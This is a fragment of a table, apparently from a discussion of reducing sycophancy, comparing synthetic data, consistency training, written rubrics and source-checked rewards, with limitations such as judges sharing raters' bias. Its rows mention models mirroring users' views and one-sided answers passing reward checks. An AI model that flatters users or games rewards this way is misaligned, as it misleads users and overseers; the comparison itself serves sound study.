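| Synthetic data with known answers | Partly | Yes | No | The lesson may not carry over to politics |
| Consistency training | No | Yes | No | Everyone gets the same error |
| Written principles and rubrics | Only if they score accuracy | Yes, if they penalise mirroring | Yes | The judge may share the raters' bias |
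| Source-checked rewards | Yes | Only when it involves false claims | Only when it involves false claims | True but one-sided answers pass |
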